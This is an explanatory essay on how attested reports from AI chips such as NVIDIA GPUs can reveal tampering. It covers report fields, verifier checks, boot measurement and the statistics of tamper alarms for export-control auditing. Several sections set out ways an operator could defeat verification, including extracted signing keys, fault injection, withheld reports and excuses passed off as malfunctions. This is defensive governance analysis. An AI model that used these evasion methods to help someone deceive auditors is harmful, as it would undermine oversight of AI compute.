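# Signs of tampering in the attested reports of AI chips

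## What an attested report contains and who might tamper with the chip

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large neural networks. Most AI chips in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of these GPUs. The chips depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware, and on settings that control, for example, whether debugging tools can access the chip's internals. Anyone who changes the firmware or settings can change what the chip does without changing how it looks from the outside.

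Attestation is a way to detect such changes remotely. A device proves its identity and state to a remote party by signing statements about itself. The signed message is the attested report, and the remote party, called the verifier, checks it and decides whether to trust the chip. GPUs acquired this ability because of cloud computing. Before a company sends confidential data to a GPU it rents in somebody else's data center, it wants to know that the operator has not interfered with the hardware. Export controls have since created a second use. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there, and a chip that can report on itself might help an auditor find out what happened to it.

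In both settings, the verifier never examines the chip. It has only a message received over a network and any readings that came with it. Any sign of tampering must be in the message or the readings, or in the message's failure to arrive.

### One report from start to finish

The verifier begins the exchange by generating a nonce, a fresh random number, and sending it to the chip, which must include it in the report. Without a nonce, an attacker could record a good report before tampering with the chip and keep sending that recording afterward.

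The root of trust, the small part of the chip that measures the rest and holds the signing key, produces the report. A measurement is a cryptographic hash or other value that records which firmware or configuration the chip loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The root of trust collects the measurements as the chip starts up, combines them with the nonce and the other fields in one message, and signs it with a private key. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust itself, so the verifier has to trust it.

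NVIDIA has published little about how its chips produce attested reports. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together an account of the Hopper generation from patents, talks, open-source driver code and the researchers' own experiments. According to the paper, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacturing, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. The key that signs reports comes from a hierarchy of cryptographic identities in the silicon. The researchers could not establish which processor produces the report. NVIDIA's patents describe an engine called SEC2 doing this, while a presentation names the Foundation Security Processor. The researchers think the difference doesn't affect users, which is probably right, but it shows how little outsiders can confirm about the component that the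 rest of the system depends on.

The report then goes back to the verifier, which checks it. NVIDIA runs a service that does this, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, and also publishes software for customers who would rather check reports themselves. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the outcomes that the service and the software record, and readers can infer the checks from that list.

The certificate chain is logically the first thing to check, though the code may check it later. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. A higher authority signs the chip's certificate, another signs that authority's certificate, and so on up to a root that NVIDIA controls. The verifier confirms that the chain is valid and that no certificate in it has expired, then asks an online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. This query has its own nonce,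 so that nobody can replay an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate. The verifier also confirms that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

Next, the verifier uses the public key from the certificate to check the signature on the report. This check fails if anyone changed even one bit of the report in transit. The verifier also compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.

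The last step is to compare the chip's measurements with reference values, the measurements that the manufacturer says an untampered chip should show. NVIDIA publishes these in files, one for the driver (the program through which the server's operating system controls the GPU) and one for the VBIOS (firmware that starts the card). The verifier checks the signatures and certificates of these files too, and checks that each file is for the version that the GPU has. Then it compares the measurements and records success or failure. Version 3.0 of the remote service's claims lacks the field that listed mismatched measurements in version 1.0, so a verifier who relies only on the newer claims learns that something failed to match but has to look elsewhere to find out what.

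Some of the recorded outcomes concern the verifier's own circumstances, such as whether it could download the reference file. A "false" there most likely means that a server was down.

A report that passes every check shows that somebody holding the chip's key signed these values after the verifier sent its nonce, and that the values match the manufacturer's. Concluding that the chip itself signed them requires assuming that the key has never left the chip.

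### The fields, and which of them a report must have

NVIDIA's list gives a verifier's conclusions about NVIDIA chips. The most useful public document on the message itself is the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared specifications for data-center hardware. The Entity Attestation Token is a general format for attested reports, developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. A profile narrows such a format to a fixed set of fields and rules. The OCP profile covers accelerators, hard drives and other data-center devices, so that a verifier doesn't have to handle a new format for every vendor.

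The profile requires four fields: the nonce, the debug status, the measurements, and an identifier for the profile. The table shows the profile's fields alongside the outcomes in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's list.

| Kind of field | Outcome NVIDIA's verifier records | Field in a report that follows the profile | Required by the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The nonce, and whether it matches | Nonce | Yes |
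| Debugging | Debug facilities enabled or disabled | Debug status | Yes |
| Firmware and settings | Whether measurements match reference values | Measurements | Yes |
| Format | Version of the claims list | Profile identifier | Yes |
| Identity | Device identifier, hardware model, firmware maker | Device identifiers, hardware model, hardware maker | No |
| Versions | Driver and VBIOS versions | Firmware version and security version number, inside the measurements | Recommended |
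| Start-up protection | Secure boot on or off | No field of its own | No |
| Time and restarts | None | Uptime, boot count, boot seed | No |

The measurements field has three groups of entries. The first should give a version, a hash, and a security version number for each piece of firmware. The manufacturer raises the security version number only when a release fixes a security flaw. This group also has a place for a "journey" hash, which accumulates over firmware changes, whereas the ordinary hash covers only the current firmware. The second group describes the hardware, including fuse settings, memory encryption, and the device's stage of life. The third describes software settings, including whether debugging is on.

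The last row of the table contains the fields that could expose an unexplained restart, but all of them are optional, which is awkward for detecting tampering. Uptime is the number of seconds since the chip started, the boot count is the number of times it has started, and the boot seed is a value that distinguishes one session from the next. The Open Compute Project describes its optional fields as typically non-verifiable and informational, and treats the four required fields as sufficient to judge a device's security. This is understandable, because a manufacturer can publish the correct firmware hash in advance but not the correct boot count. A boot count is informative only if the verifier can compare it with earlier reports or some other record of when the server restarted. A vendor could go further within the profile, which allows up to five private fields.

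Every value in the report, required or optional, is a signed field, meaning that the chip's own signature covers it. The certificates travel in an unsigned part of the message, which is harmless because each has its own signature. The chip's signature protects a value from change after the root of trust has recorded it, but does not ensure that the recorded value was correct. The profile explicitly takes no position on whether the software that assembles the report is itself attested or the verifier simply has to trust it.

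### Readings that the chip does not sign

Servers also send a lot of information about their GPUs that no chip has signed. Software on the server collects readings such as power or temperature, which are usually called host telemetry. Host telemetry and signed reports often appear on the same dashboard, where they are easy to confuse. For example, Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA made generally available in 2026, handles both.

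The owner of the GPUs installs a small program, the agent, on each server. For the integrity check, the agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU and forwards them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or on demand, and works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper chips but does not collect attested reports from them, although Hopper can produce such reports, as the work by Gu and colleagues shows. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide also limits the check to systems outside confidential-computing mode, in which a GPU and a customer's virtual machine encrypt their traffic to keep the server's operator from reading it.

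The same agent gathers power draw, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth and error counts, and streams them to NVIDIA in near real time. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for the agent, these readings go from the GPU to the driver, then to a management library called NVML, a monitoring program called DCGM, the agent, and finally the network. Everything between the GPU and the network is software on the operator's server, and an operator with administrator rights can replace any of it. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but this doesn't assure NVIDIA that a given server is running the published version.

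Signed measurements also pass through the agent, where a dishonest operator can block them but cannot alter them without invalidating the signature. The operator can both block and alter telemetry, so the evidence that arrives continuously and is most relevant to what the chip is computing is also the easiest to falsify. The signed evidence is a single verdict per day, so the verifier may have to rely on the operator's software alone for nearly 24 hours between checks.

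This began to matter for export control on November 30, 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, will use the records in its audits. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

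The company described the tool's purpose as verifying the identity and location of its products. Attestation works well for identity, but neither NVIDIA's list of claims nor the Open Compute Project's profile has a field for location. The attested report can therefore establish which chip produced it, but the chip's location has to be established by other means. Under the current documentation, a provider with nothing newer than Hopper chips could apparently run Fleet Intelligence as required and never send an attested report.

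Firms will have a strong reason to install the tool, whatever they think of it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if that helped get GPUs approved. A smuggler posing as a legitimate provider would have the same reason to install it, and would then be running the monitoring software on a machine he controls.

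The Chip Security Act may extend the practice. It would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking where exported AI chips are, or for monitoring stocks of them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was in the House's final version of the annual defense policy bill on December 9, 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

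### The attackers that NVIDIA's design has in mind

A threat model specifies which attackers and attacks a design is meant to resist. Gu and colleagues reconstruct NVIDIA's threat model for Hopper's confidential-computing mode. The attacker may be an outside intruder or a malicious administrator at the cloud company, and may control the server's operating system, boot firmware and hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers). The attacker may also have physical access to the hardware, and can change the GPU's settings, load different firmware, and tap the PCIe connection between the GPU and the rest of the server.

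The threat model excludes what Gu and colleagues call advanced physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package and probing the links between its cores and the adjacent high-bandwidth memory. They consider such attacks highly impractical in the real world. The exclusion matters because the GPU does not encrypt its own memory while running and relies on access controls to keep others out. It is less clear whether the model covers fault injection, since the team's description does not mention it. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings so that it makes an error useful to the attacker.

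Denial of service is also out of scope, so an attacker who pulls the card out of the server is treated as having only stopped it from working.

These limits are sensible for a cloud customer, who wants to protect the data in a particular job and will notice if the GPU vanishes and take the job elsewhere. An export-control auditor, however, suspects the chip's owner, who may have the chip for years, may have thousands more like it, and can sacrifice a few while learning how to open them. The owner may also want a chip to stop reporting. An attack can be impractical for a thief who wants one tenant's data but worthwhile for an organization that wants a warehouse of chips to report falsely. NVIDIA's threat model was meant to protect customers' data from the host, so it is a poor guide to what an auditor can ignore.

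### Four cases

Which signals are any use depends on what the attacker has managed to do. Four cases cover most of the ground.

**Altered or outdated firmware.** The attacker gets the chip to run firmware other than NVIDIA's current release, and may need no more than administrator access to the server. Running modified firmware first requires a flaw in secure boot, which is meant to stop the chip from running firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature. An old release passes the signature check because NVIDIA signed it. Secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not since revoked it, which is one reason Gu and colleagues give for also having attestation. As long as the root of trust is intact, its measurements are accurate, and a verifier can find the evidence by checking the report's signed fields.

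An attacker with **laboratory access** has the chip on a bench and can use instruments to open the package, probe it or inject faults. How far the report can still be trusted depends on what the attacker managed to do. Only reading data off a memory link may leave every signed field unchanged, but forcing the root of trust into an error may produce a false measurement with a valid signature. This may take many failed attempts, which can cause restarts and crashes. The attacker also has to work on each chip separately and risks destroying it.

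An attacker with **an extracted signing key** has somehow obtained a copy of the private key that the chip uses to sign its reports. He can write a report on an ordinary computer, fill in the expected measurements, add the verifier's nonce and sign the result. This report will pass every check described above, including the nonce check, because the nonce guards only against old reports and this one is new. The forgery may still be exposed if the real chip is responding to requests somewhere else or the reports disagree with the server's records, and NVIDIA can revoke the certificate once it has grounds for suspicion. If keys are unique to each chip, as Gu and colleagues describe, one stolen key lets the attacker impersonate one chip, but a key stolen from higher up the certificate chain would be far worse.

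**An unaltered chip doing undeclared work.** Suppose an operator tells an auditor that a group of GPUs is serving a chatbot to customers, but uses them to train a new model. Nobody has altered the firmware, the package or the key. The attested reports are genuine and every value in them is correct, because neither NVIDIA's claims nor the profile's standard fields describe what the chip is computing. This is misuse rather than tampering, and even a perfect attestation system would not detect it. If anything reveals the training, it will be the power and utilization readings, which come through the operator's own software.

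## When an anomaly counts as evidence of tampering

An anomaly is anything the verifier did not expect, such as a firmware hash that matches no reference value, a restart with no explanation in the logs, or a missing report. A fault is an accidental failure of hardware or software, such as a worn power connector or a driver bug. Faults cause many anomalies, but so do ordinary events, such as a firmware update that nobody told the verifier about. A tamper signal is an anomaly that is more common on tampered chips than on untampered ones.

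By this definition, a tamper signal can have a harmless cause nearly every time it appears. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, has a process for working out which anomalies matter. A technical report on its procedures, *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, notes that anomalies "normally result from innocent causes." Innocent causes are common in AI data centers too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days.

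### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signal is. It is the probability that a tampered chip shows the anomaly, divided by the probability that a sound chip shows it. A ratio of 1 means that the anomaly is no evidence either way. To get from the ratio to the chance that a particular chip is a tampered one, the verifier also needs to know how common tampered chips are. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

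odds of tampering after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 100,000 chips report their boot counts every day, so the verifier can spot a restart that no log explains. On any given day, 0.1% of untampered chips show an unexplained restart for harmless reasons. Attackers have tampered with ten of the chips, and each of these shows such a restart on half of all days.

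Suppose 10 of 100,000 chips have been tampered with, and a daily test flags half of the tampered chips and 0.1% of the sound ones. The verifier gets about 5 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so an alarm is right about 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500, but the odds of tampering before an alarm are only about 1 to 10,000, so an alarm raises them to about 1 to 20. The alarms still narrow the search from 100,000 chips to about 105, including half of the tampered ones. This is enough to justify a quick second check of each flagged chip, but not nearly enough to justify an accusation.

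Suppose the second check is of the firmware measurements, and that a mismatch appears on half of tampered chips and 1% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. If mismatches and restarts have unrelated causes, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds of tampering then rise from 1:20 to 50:20, so about 71% of chips with both anomalies have been tampered with. But on an average day only 2.5 of the ten tampered chips show both, so requiring both would miss most of them.

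| Chips on an average day | Tampered | Sound | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Unexplained restart | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Restart and mismatch, unrelated causes | 2.5 | 1 | 71% |
| Restart and mismatch, shared cause | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |

In the last row, the two anomalies share a cause, because a firmware update both restarts the chip and changes its measurements. If updates cause half of the harmless restarts and the manufacturer is slow to publish new reference values, about 50 of the 100 sound chips with an unexplained restart will also show a mismatch, as will half of the tampered ones. A mismatch still has a ratio of 50 across the whole fleet, but its ratio is 1 among chips that have just restarted, so the verifier learns nothing from it. When a chip shows both anomalies, the relevant ratio for one is always its ratio among chips that already show the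 other.

Waiting for an anomaly to recur has the same weakness. If harmless restarts hit chips at random, a second restart the next day raises the odds of tampering from 1:20 to 25:1. But 100 false alarms a day could also come from 200 untampered chips with bad power connectors, each restarting on half of all days, as the tampered chips do. After watching for a year, the verifier could still have 210 suspects, of which only ten, or about 5%, were tampered with, the same share as after a single restart. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which deals with hackers on computer networks, proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. For chips, waiting helps only if the harmless causes go away by themselves.

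The arithmetic comes from an older problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving ten entries. If a detector flagged all twenty of those entries but also one in 100,000 innocent entries, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it flagged one in 1,000 innocent entries, about 2% would be right. Detecting only 70% of the intrusive entries, at the lower false-alarm rate, would reduce the two-thirds only to 58%. Lowering the false-alarm rate can help more because it can fall tenfold repeatedly, while the detection rate can't exceed 100%. In the chip example, the share of correct alarms would rise from 5% to 9% if a tampered chip showed the anomaly every day instead of on half of days, but to 33% if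 harmless restarts were cut tenfold.

How strongly an alarm suggests tampering also depends on the site. If the verifier has reason to think that one in ten chips at a site has been tampered with, perhaps because of odd shipping records, the same unexplained restart would be due to tampering about 98% of the time.

Likelihood ratios will be hard to estimate in practice. A verifier can measure the false-alarm rate by watching chips it has good reason to trust. It has no similar set of chips known to be tampered with, so researchers have to estimate how often tampering produces the anomaly by attacking chips in a laboratory and recording what appears in the reports. A real attacker may use a different method, and will prefer the one that is hardest to detect.

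### Four ways to defeat a signal

An attacker who knows what the verifier looks for can avoid leaving a trace, change the value before the chip signs it, withhold the report, or supply an innocent explanation for the anomaly.

To leave no trace, an attacker has to pick an attack that disturbs nothing the chip reports, which rules out many attacks and requires knowing in advance which ones qualify. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that attackers can practice on replicas and use on the real system only what has proved reliable. Many of the failed attempts, with their crashes and restarts, would then happen on chips that no verifier is watching, though the attacker would need spare chips and time.

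An attacker needs control of the root of trust or a copy of its key to change a signed field before the chip signs it, but needs only administrator rights on the server to change host telemetry.

Anyone can withhold a report by unplugging a cable, but the missing report is itself an anomaly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should frequently send an "all OK" message and that somebody should investigate any chip that misses one. This only works if working chips rarely miss a message, and even then the operator can always claim that the chip has failed.

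An operator can leave an anomaly in the report and offer the verifier an innocent explanation, such as an update, a power cut or a failed part. An operator with thousands of sound chips can also restart them needlessly until unexplained restarts look routine. If this raised the restart rate of sound chips in the example from 0.1% to 1% a day, the share of alarms caused by tampering would fall from 5% to 0.5%. Axelsson repeats security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms. But an operator whose chips restart ten times as often as everyone else's invites questions about all of them.

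### The covert attacker

How far an attacker will go depends on what he would lose if he were caught. A covert attacker will cheat if he can get away with it but loses if the verifier catches him even once. The idea comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007), a paper on secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either "semi-honest" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn extra information, or malicious ones, who will do anything. Protocols that could withstand malicious parties were too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies, politicians and diplomats fall in between, because they would cheat but wouldn't risk the embarrassment of getting caught.

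The definition of covert security guarantees that honest parties detect a successful cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other picks one at random to open and check. A party that rigs one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught. If there are ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance is nine in ten.

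For AI chips, the covert attacker might be a cloud provider that wants to keep buying NVIDIA's GPUs, or a government that wants to stay in a treaty while breaking it. The argument for deterrence doesn't apply to a smuggler whose chips are already beyond anyone's reach, because he may have little to lose if they stop reporting.

That argument has four premises:

1. The attacker would lose more from getting caught than he would gain from tampering.
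2. Tampering has some chance of producing a signal that reaches the verifier.
3. The verifier will act on the signal, and the attacker expects this.
4. The chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the gain.

If all four hold, a rational attacker won't tamper with the chips, even when the verifier would miss most attempts. For example, if the penalty for getting caught is twenty times the gain from tampering, any chance of punishment above 5% is enough to deter the attacker. Cankaya concludes that covert attackers are far easier to defend against than open ones, who can try as often as they like. A covert attacker has to avoid detection every time, and each additional chip an operator tampers with is another chance to get caught.

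A large potential loss isn't enough by itself to deter cheating. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass their tests. The company had a great deal to lose and cheated anyway, presumably because it didn't expect to be caught.

### Blaming a malfunction

The third premise is the weak one. As Cankaya puts the objection, a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an attack, a stray cosmic ray or a software error. Attackers who can pass anomalies off as malfunctions have much less reason to fear detection, but a verifier that treats every bug as a violation will raise so many false alarms that the agreement collapses. In the example above, a verifier that punished every unexplained restart would impose penalties over 20 innocent operators' chips for each attacker's chip. No verifier could keep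 this up, so the attacker knows that his chance of punishment is close to zero, even though his chip raises an alarm on half of days.

Operators have misread signs of tampering before, in machinery far better guarded than a GPU. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recounts that the Iranians blamed the failures on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. Outside researchers eventually found the worm. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that want to evade rules on AI chips to look for firmware flaws that would be deniable if discovered, and to limit physical tampering to a few chips that they could plausibly report as "lost."

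One reply is to design the system so that the excuses don't work. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a cheat can blame "a protocol anomaly." They also consider a party who stops halfway and says that his computer crashed. If all parties save their work to disk before sending each message, an honest party can reboot and continue, so a crash that also destroys the disk at the critical moment looks very suspicious. This applies only partly to chips, because silicon wears out, unlike a protocol. Signed fields come closest to ruling out excuses, since a random transmission error won't produce a validly signed report of the wrong firmware.

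A signature also helps convince outsiders. In the original covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* fixes this by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating that it can publish. An attested report with a bad measurement has some of the same value, because anyone with the manufacturer's public certificates can check it. A power reading from the operator's own server proves very little to a third party. But the signature establishes only what the chip reported, so the operator can still dispute why the measurement was bad.

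Cankaya suggests that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, then agree on a series of steps, each with more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. His proposed system stores hashes of a data center's network traffic and later requires the operator to produce random samples of the traffic itself. An operator who can't produce data that matches the hash fails the check, whatever the reason. But if rerunning the computation gives a different output, that leads to an investigation, because a technical problem could be responsible. A rule as strict as the one for missing data could cover "lost" chips. The operator would agree in advance to hand over any chip that stops reporting, working or not, and any chip he couldn't produce would count against him. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would consist of, calling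 it partly a political question, so a method for separating error from malice still has to be worked out.

One encouraging point from the nuclear precedent is that states can discuss an acceptable error rate in advance. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group in 1977 gave the IAEA numerical goals for the probability of a false alarm, as well as for the probability and speed of detection. These goals were provisional, non-binding guidelines for planning inspections.

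Baliga and colleagues give a more formal reason to care about false alarms. In their model, several potential attackers face a defender who sees an unreliable signal and decides whom to punish. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but collecting more evidence sometimes weakens it. If a signal is already strong enough for the defender to punish, further evidence may sort the cases into near-certain and doubtful ones. The defender will let the doubtful ones go, so attackers expect less punishment. The defender also does better by committing to a policy in advance, though not to harsher punishment after every signal. For chips, this supports fixing a threshold before the first alarm and sticking to it, because continuing to ask for more evidence once the threshold is met can weaken deterrence.

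### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

The hardware doesn't have to be impregnable if deterrence can work. Tamper-evident hardware keeps marks of interference for an inspector to find. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to make interference useless, usually by destroying the chip when somebody breaks into its enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as "tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in." Both kinds need to detect the attack, but with tamper-evident hardware people decide how to respond.

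Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case for tamper evidence on who the attackers are. Commercial firms will mostly attack firmware and software, which existing protections can in principle handle. Well-funded groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's voltage. States can edit the circuits of individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore wants tampering to cost the first two groups more than compliance would, and to leave evidence when a state does it, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear material. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states. Tamper evidence does little to reveal such a backdoor, because the chip arrives already compromised and no one has to break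 into it.

Petrie and Aarne come to a similar view and are clearer about its limits. They think tamper evidence is enough for verifying what has happened, because an attacker couldn't tamper with many devices unnoticed. It is also probably quicker to build, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. But it isn't enough for a promise about the future, because a government that decides to break a treaty openly doesn't care about leaving marks. The chip would have to disable itself before the attacker gets control. Even then, Petrie and Aarne expect that states could defeat the best enclosures available today.

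False alarms strengthen the case for making chips tamper-evident rather than self-destructing. If chips destroyed themselves at the first unexplained restart, the fleet in the example above would lose 100 sound chips on the first day along with five tampered ones. A false alarm from a tamper-evident chip requires only an inspection.

Petrie and Aarne defend imperfect security by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations less attractive. The example is a poor one, because the Soviet Union ran a huge covert biological weapons program while it was a party to the convention. Evidence deters violations only if someone can collect it. Cankaya therefore doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone and wants cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware for the foreseeable future. A verifier that has none of these and never visits the site can't see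 a broken seal, so it will learn of a break-in only if the attack changes the chip's reports or stops them from arriving.

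## Firmware measurements that do not match

A firmware measurement doesn't match when the chip's hash of its firmware differs from the hash the manufacturer published for the genuine release. A mismatch can be a sign of tampering, but sound chips also produce mismatches that their users can't explain, and a chip under an attacker's control can produce measurements that all match. Both problems come from the way chips measure their own firmware.

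### Measured boot and secure boot

A chip starts in stages. When the power comes on, it runs the boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM loads a piece of firmware, which loads the next piece, and so on until the chip is ready. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next stage's code and stores the hash before running that code.

Each stage stores the next stage's hash before running it, so an unmodified stage always records the first malicious one, as long as the malicious code can't edit the record later. For example, if an attacker replaces the third stage, the replacement could store a false hash for the fourth, but the second stage has already stored the replacement's own hash.

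One common way to protect the record is a register that software can add to but never overwrite. To add a measurement, the hardware computes

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

and keeps only the result. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious code can add further measurements, but it can't find one that brings the register to the value the genuine firmware would have produced, because that would mean working backward through the hash. A restart clears the register, but it also hands control back to the boot ROM. Intel's processors have registers like this for TDX, a technology that keeps a server's operator from reading a customer's virtual machine. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the virtual machine's firmware goes into one register and the rest of the boot chain into others.

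Secure boot, unlike measured boot, stops unsigned code from running. Each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is missing or wrong. But secure boot gives a remote verifier no record of what ran, so if a chip had only secure boot, an attacker who got past the signature check would leave the verifier no trace of it. A chip with only measured boot would run the attacker's firmware and record its hash, and somebody would then have to read the record and act on it.

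*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that runs private jobs on servers whose owners the customers don't trust. Each virtual machine has an encrypted disk, and a key server automatically releases the key only if the machine's measurements match the expected ones and the GPU's report is valid. If anyone has changed the firmware, the operating system's kernel or another measured part of the boot chain, the disk stays unreadable.

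### How a Hopper GPU starts

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the startup of the H100, a Hopper GPU. They took the order in which its processors start from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum, and worked out much of the rest by watching NVIDIA's open-source driver initialize the chip.

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks the signature on its firmware. On boards that have a separate security chip made by Microchip, that chip checks the firmware too.
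2. The driver takes two firmware images from its own files on the server and puts them in ordinary server memory. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address of the first image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first image, verifies the signature and lets the image run.
4. The first image copies the second into the GPU's memory, checks it, and uses it to start the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources.
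5. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, the engine that produces the attested report according to NVIDIA's patents. This happens inside the chip, where the researchers couldn't observe it.

Part of the GPU's firmware comes from files on the operator's server. The operator can replace these files at any time, and only the signature checks stop the GPU from running the replacements.

In steps 3 and 4, the GPU copies each image before checking it. If it checked the image in server memory and copied it afterward, the operator could swap the image in between. *FAARM* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Arm's Mali GPUs, where an attacker can overwrite the firmware after the check but before the GPU runs it. A measurement taken during the check would match the genuine release even though the GPU then ran something else.

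These are all secure-boot checks. Outsiders know less about when the H100 takes its measurements and where it stores them. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU combines firmware measurements with a secret in its fuses to derive the key that signs its reports. If so, changing that firmware also changes the key, and the new key needs a new certificate. In their earlier paper, they described the key as depending on measurements of fuses instead, so this part of the reconstruction is less certain than the boot sequence.

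### What the numbered measurements cover

An H100's report contains 64 numbered measurements. NVIDIA's signed files of reference values, called manifests, each cover one version of the driver or the VBIOS. If even one measurement does not match its reference value, the verifier marks the GPU as not in the expected state.

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module and was surprised that the measurements still matched. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine can check the driver by attesting the software on the CPU side.

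An export-control auditor has a harder time detecting tampering, because the driver runs on the suspected operator's server. The operator could alter the driver to report false power or temperature readings while every firmware measurement stayed correct.

NVIDIA's GPU manifests give the measurements generic numbered names, and users have asked on the forum what the numbers stand for. The company has been more open about its network cards. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, which describes a card used to connect AI servers, lists what each entry covers and whether the manifest includes a reference value for it.

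| Entry | What it covers | In the manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8 | Version numbers | Yes |
| 2, 11 | Hashes of firmware | Yes |
| 3–6 | Hashes of firmware settings | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Security version numbers | Yes |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration | Yes |
| 13 | Hash of the "instance-based" hardware configuration | No |
| 14 | Status of debug tokens | Yes, with all bits clear |
| 15, 16 | Firmware identifiers, which should match the card's certificates | Yes |
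| 17, 51 | Device identifiers | Yes |
| 18 | Lowest acceptable security version numbers | No |
| 19–49 | Reserved | No |
| 50 | Details of debug tokens, including a nonce and the card's unique identifier | No |

NVIDIA doesn't give reasons for the omissions, but most are easy to guess. Entry 50 contains values that differ from card to card, and entry 13 probably does too, so no single reference value would fit every card. A verifier can still use these entries by saving the values each card first reports and checking later reports for changes. If a card's hardware configuration changes between two reports, somebody should be able to say why. This comparison only works if the card was sound when it made its first report.

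Entries 15 and 16 let the verifier cross-check the firmware identifier, which appears in both the measurements and the certificates. An attacker who changes it in one has to change it in the other to match.

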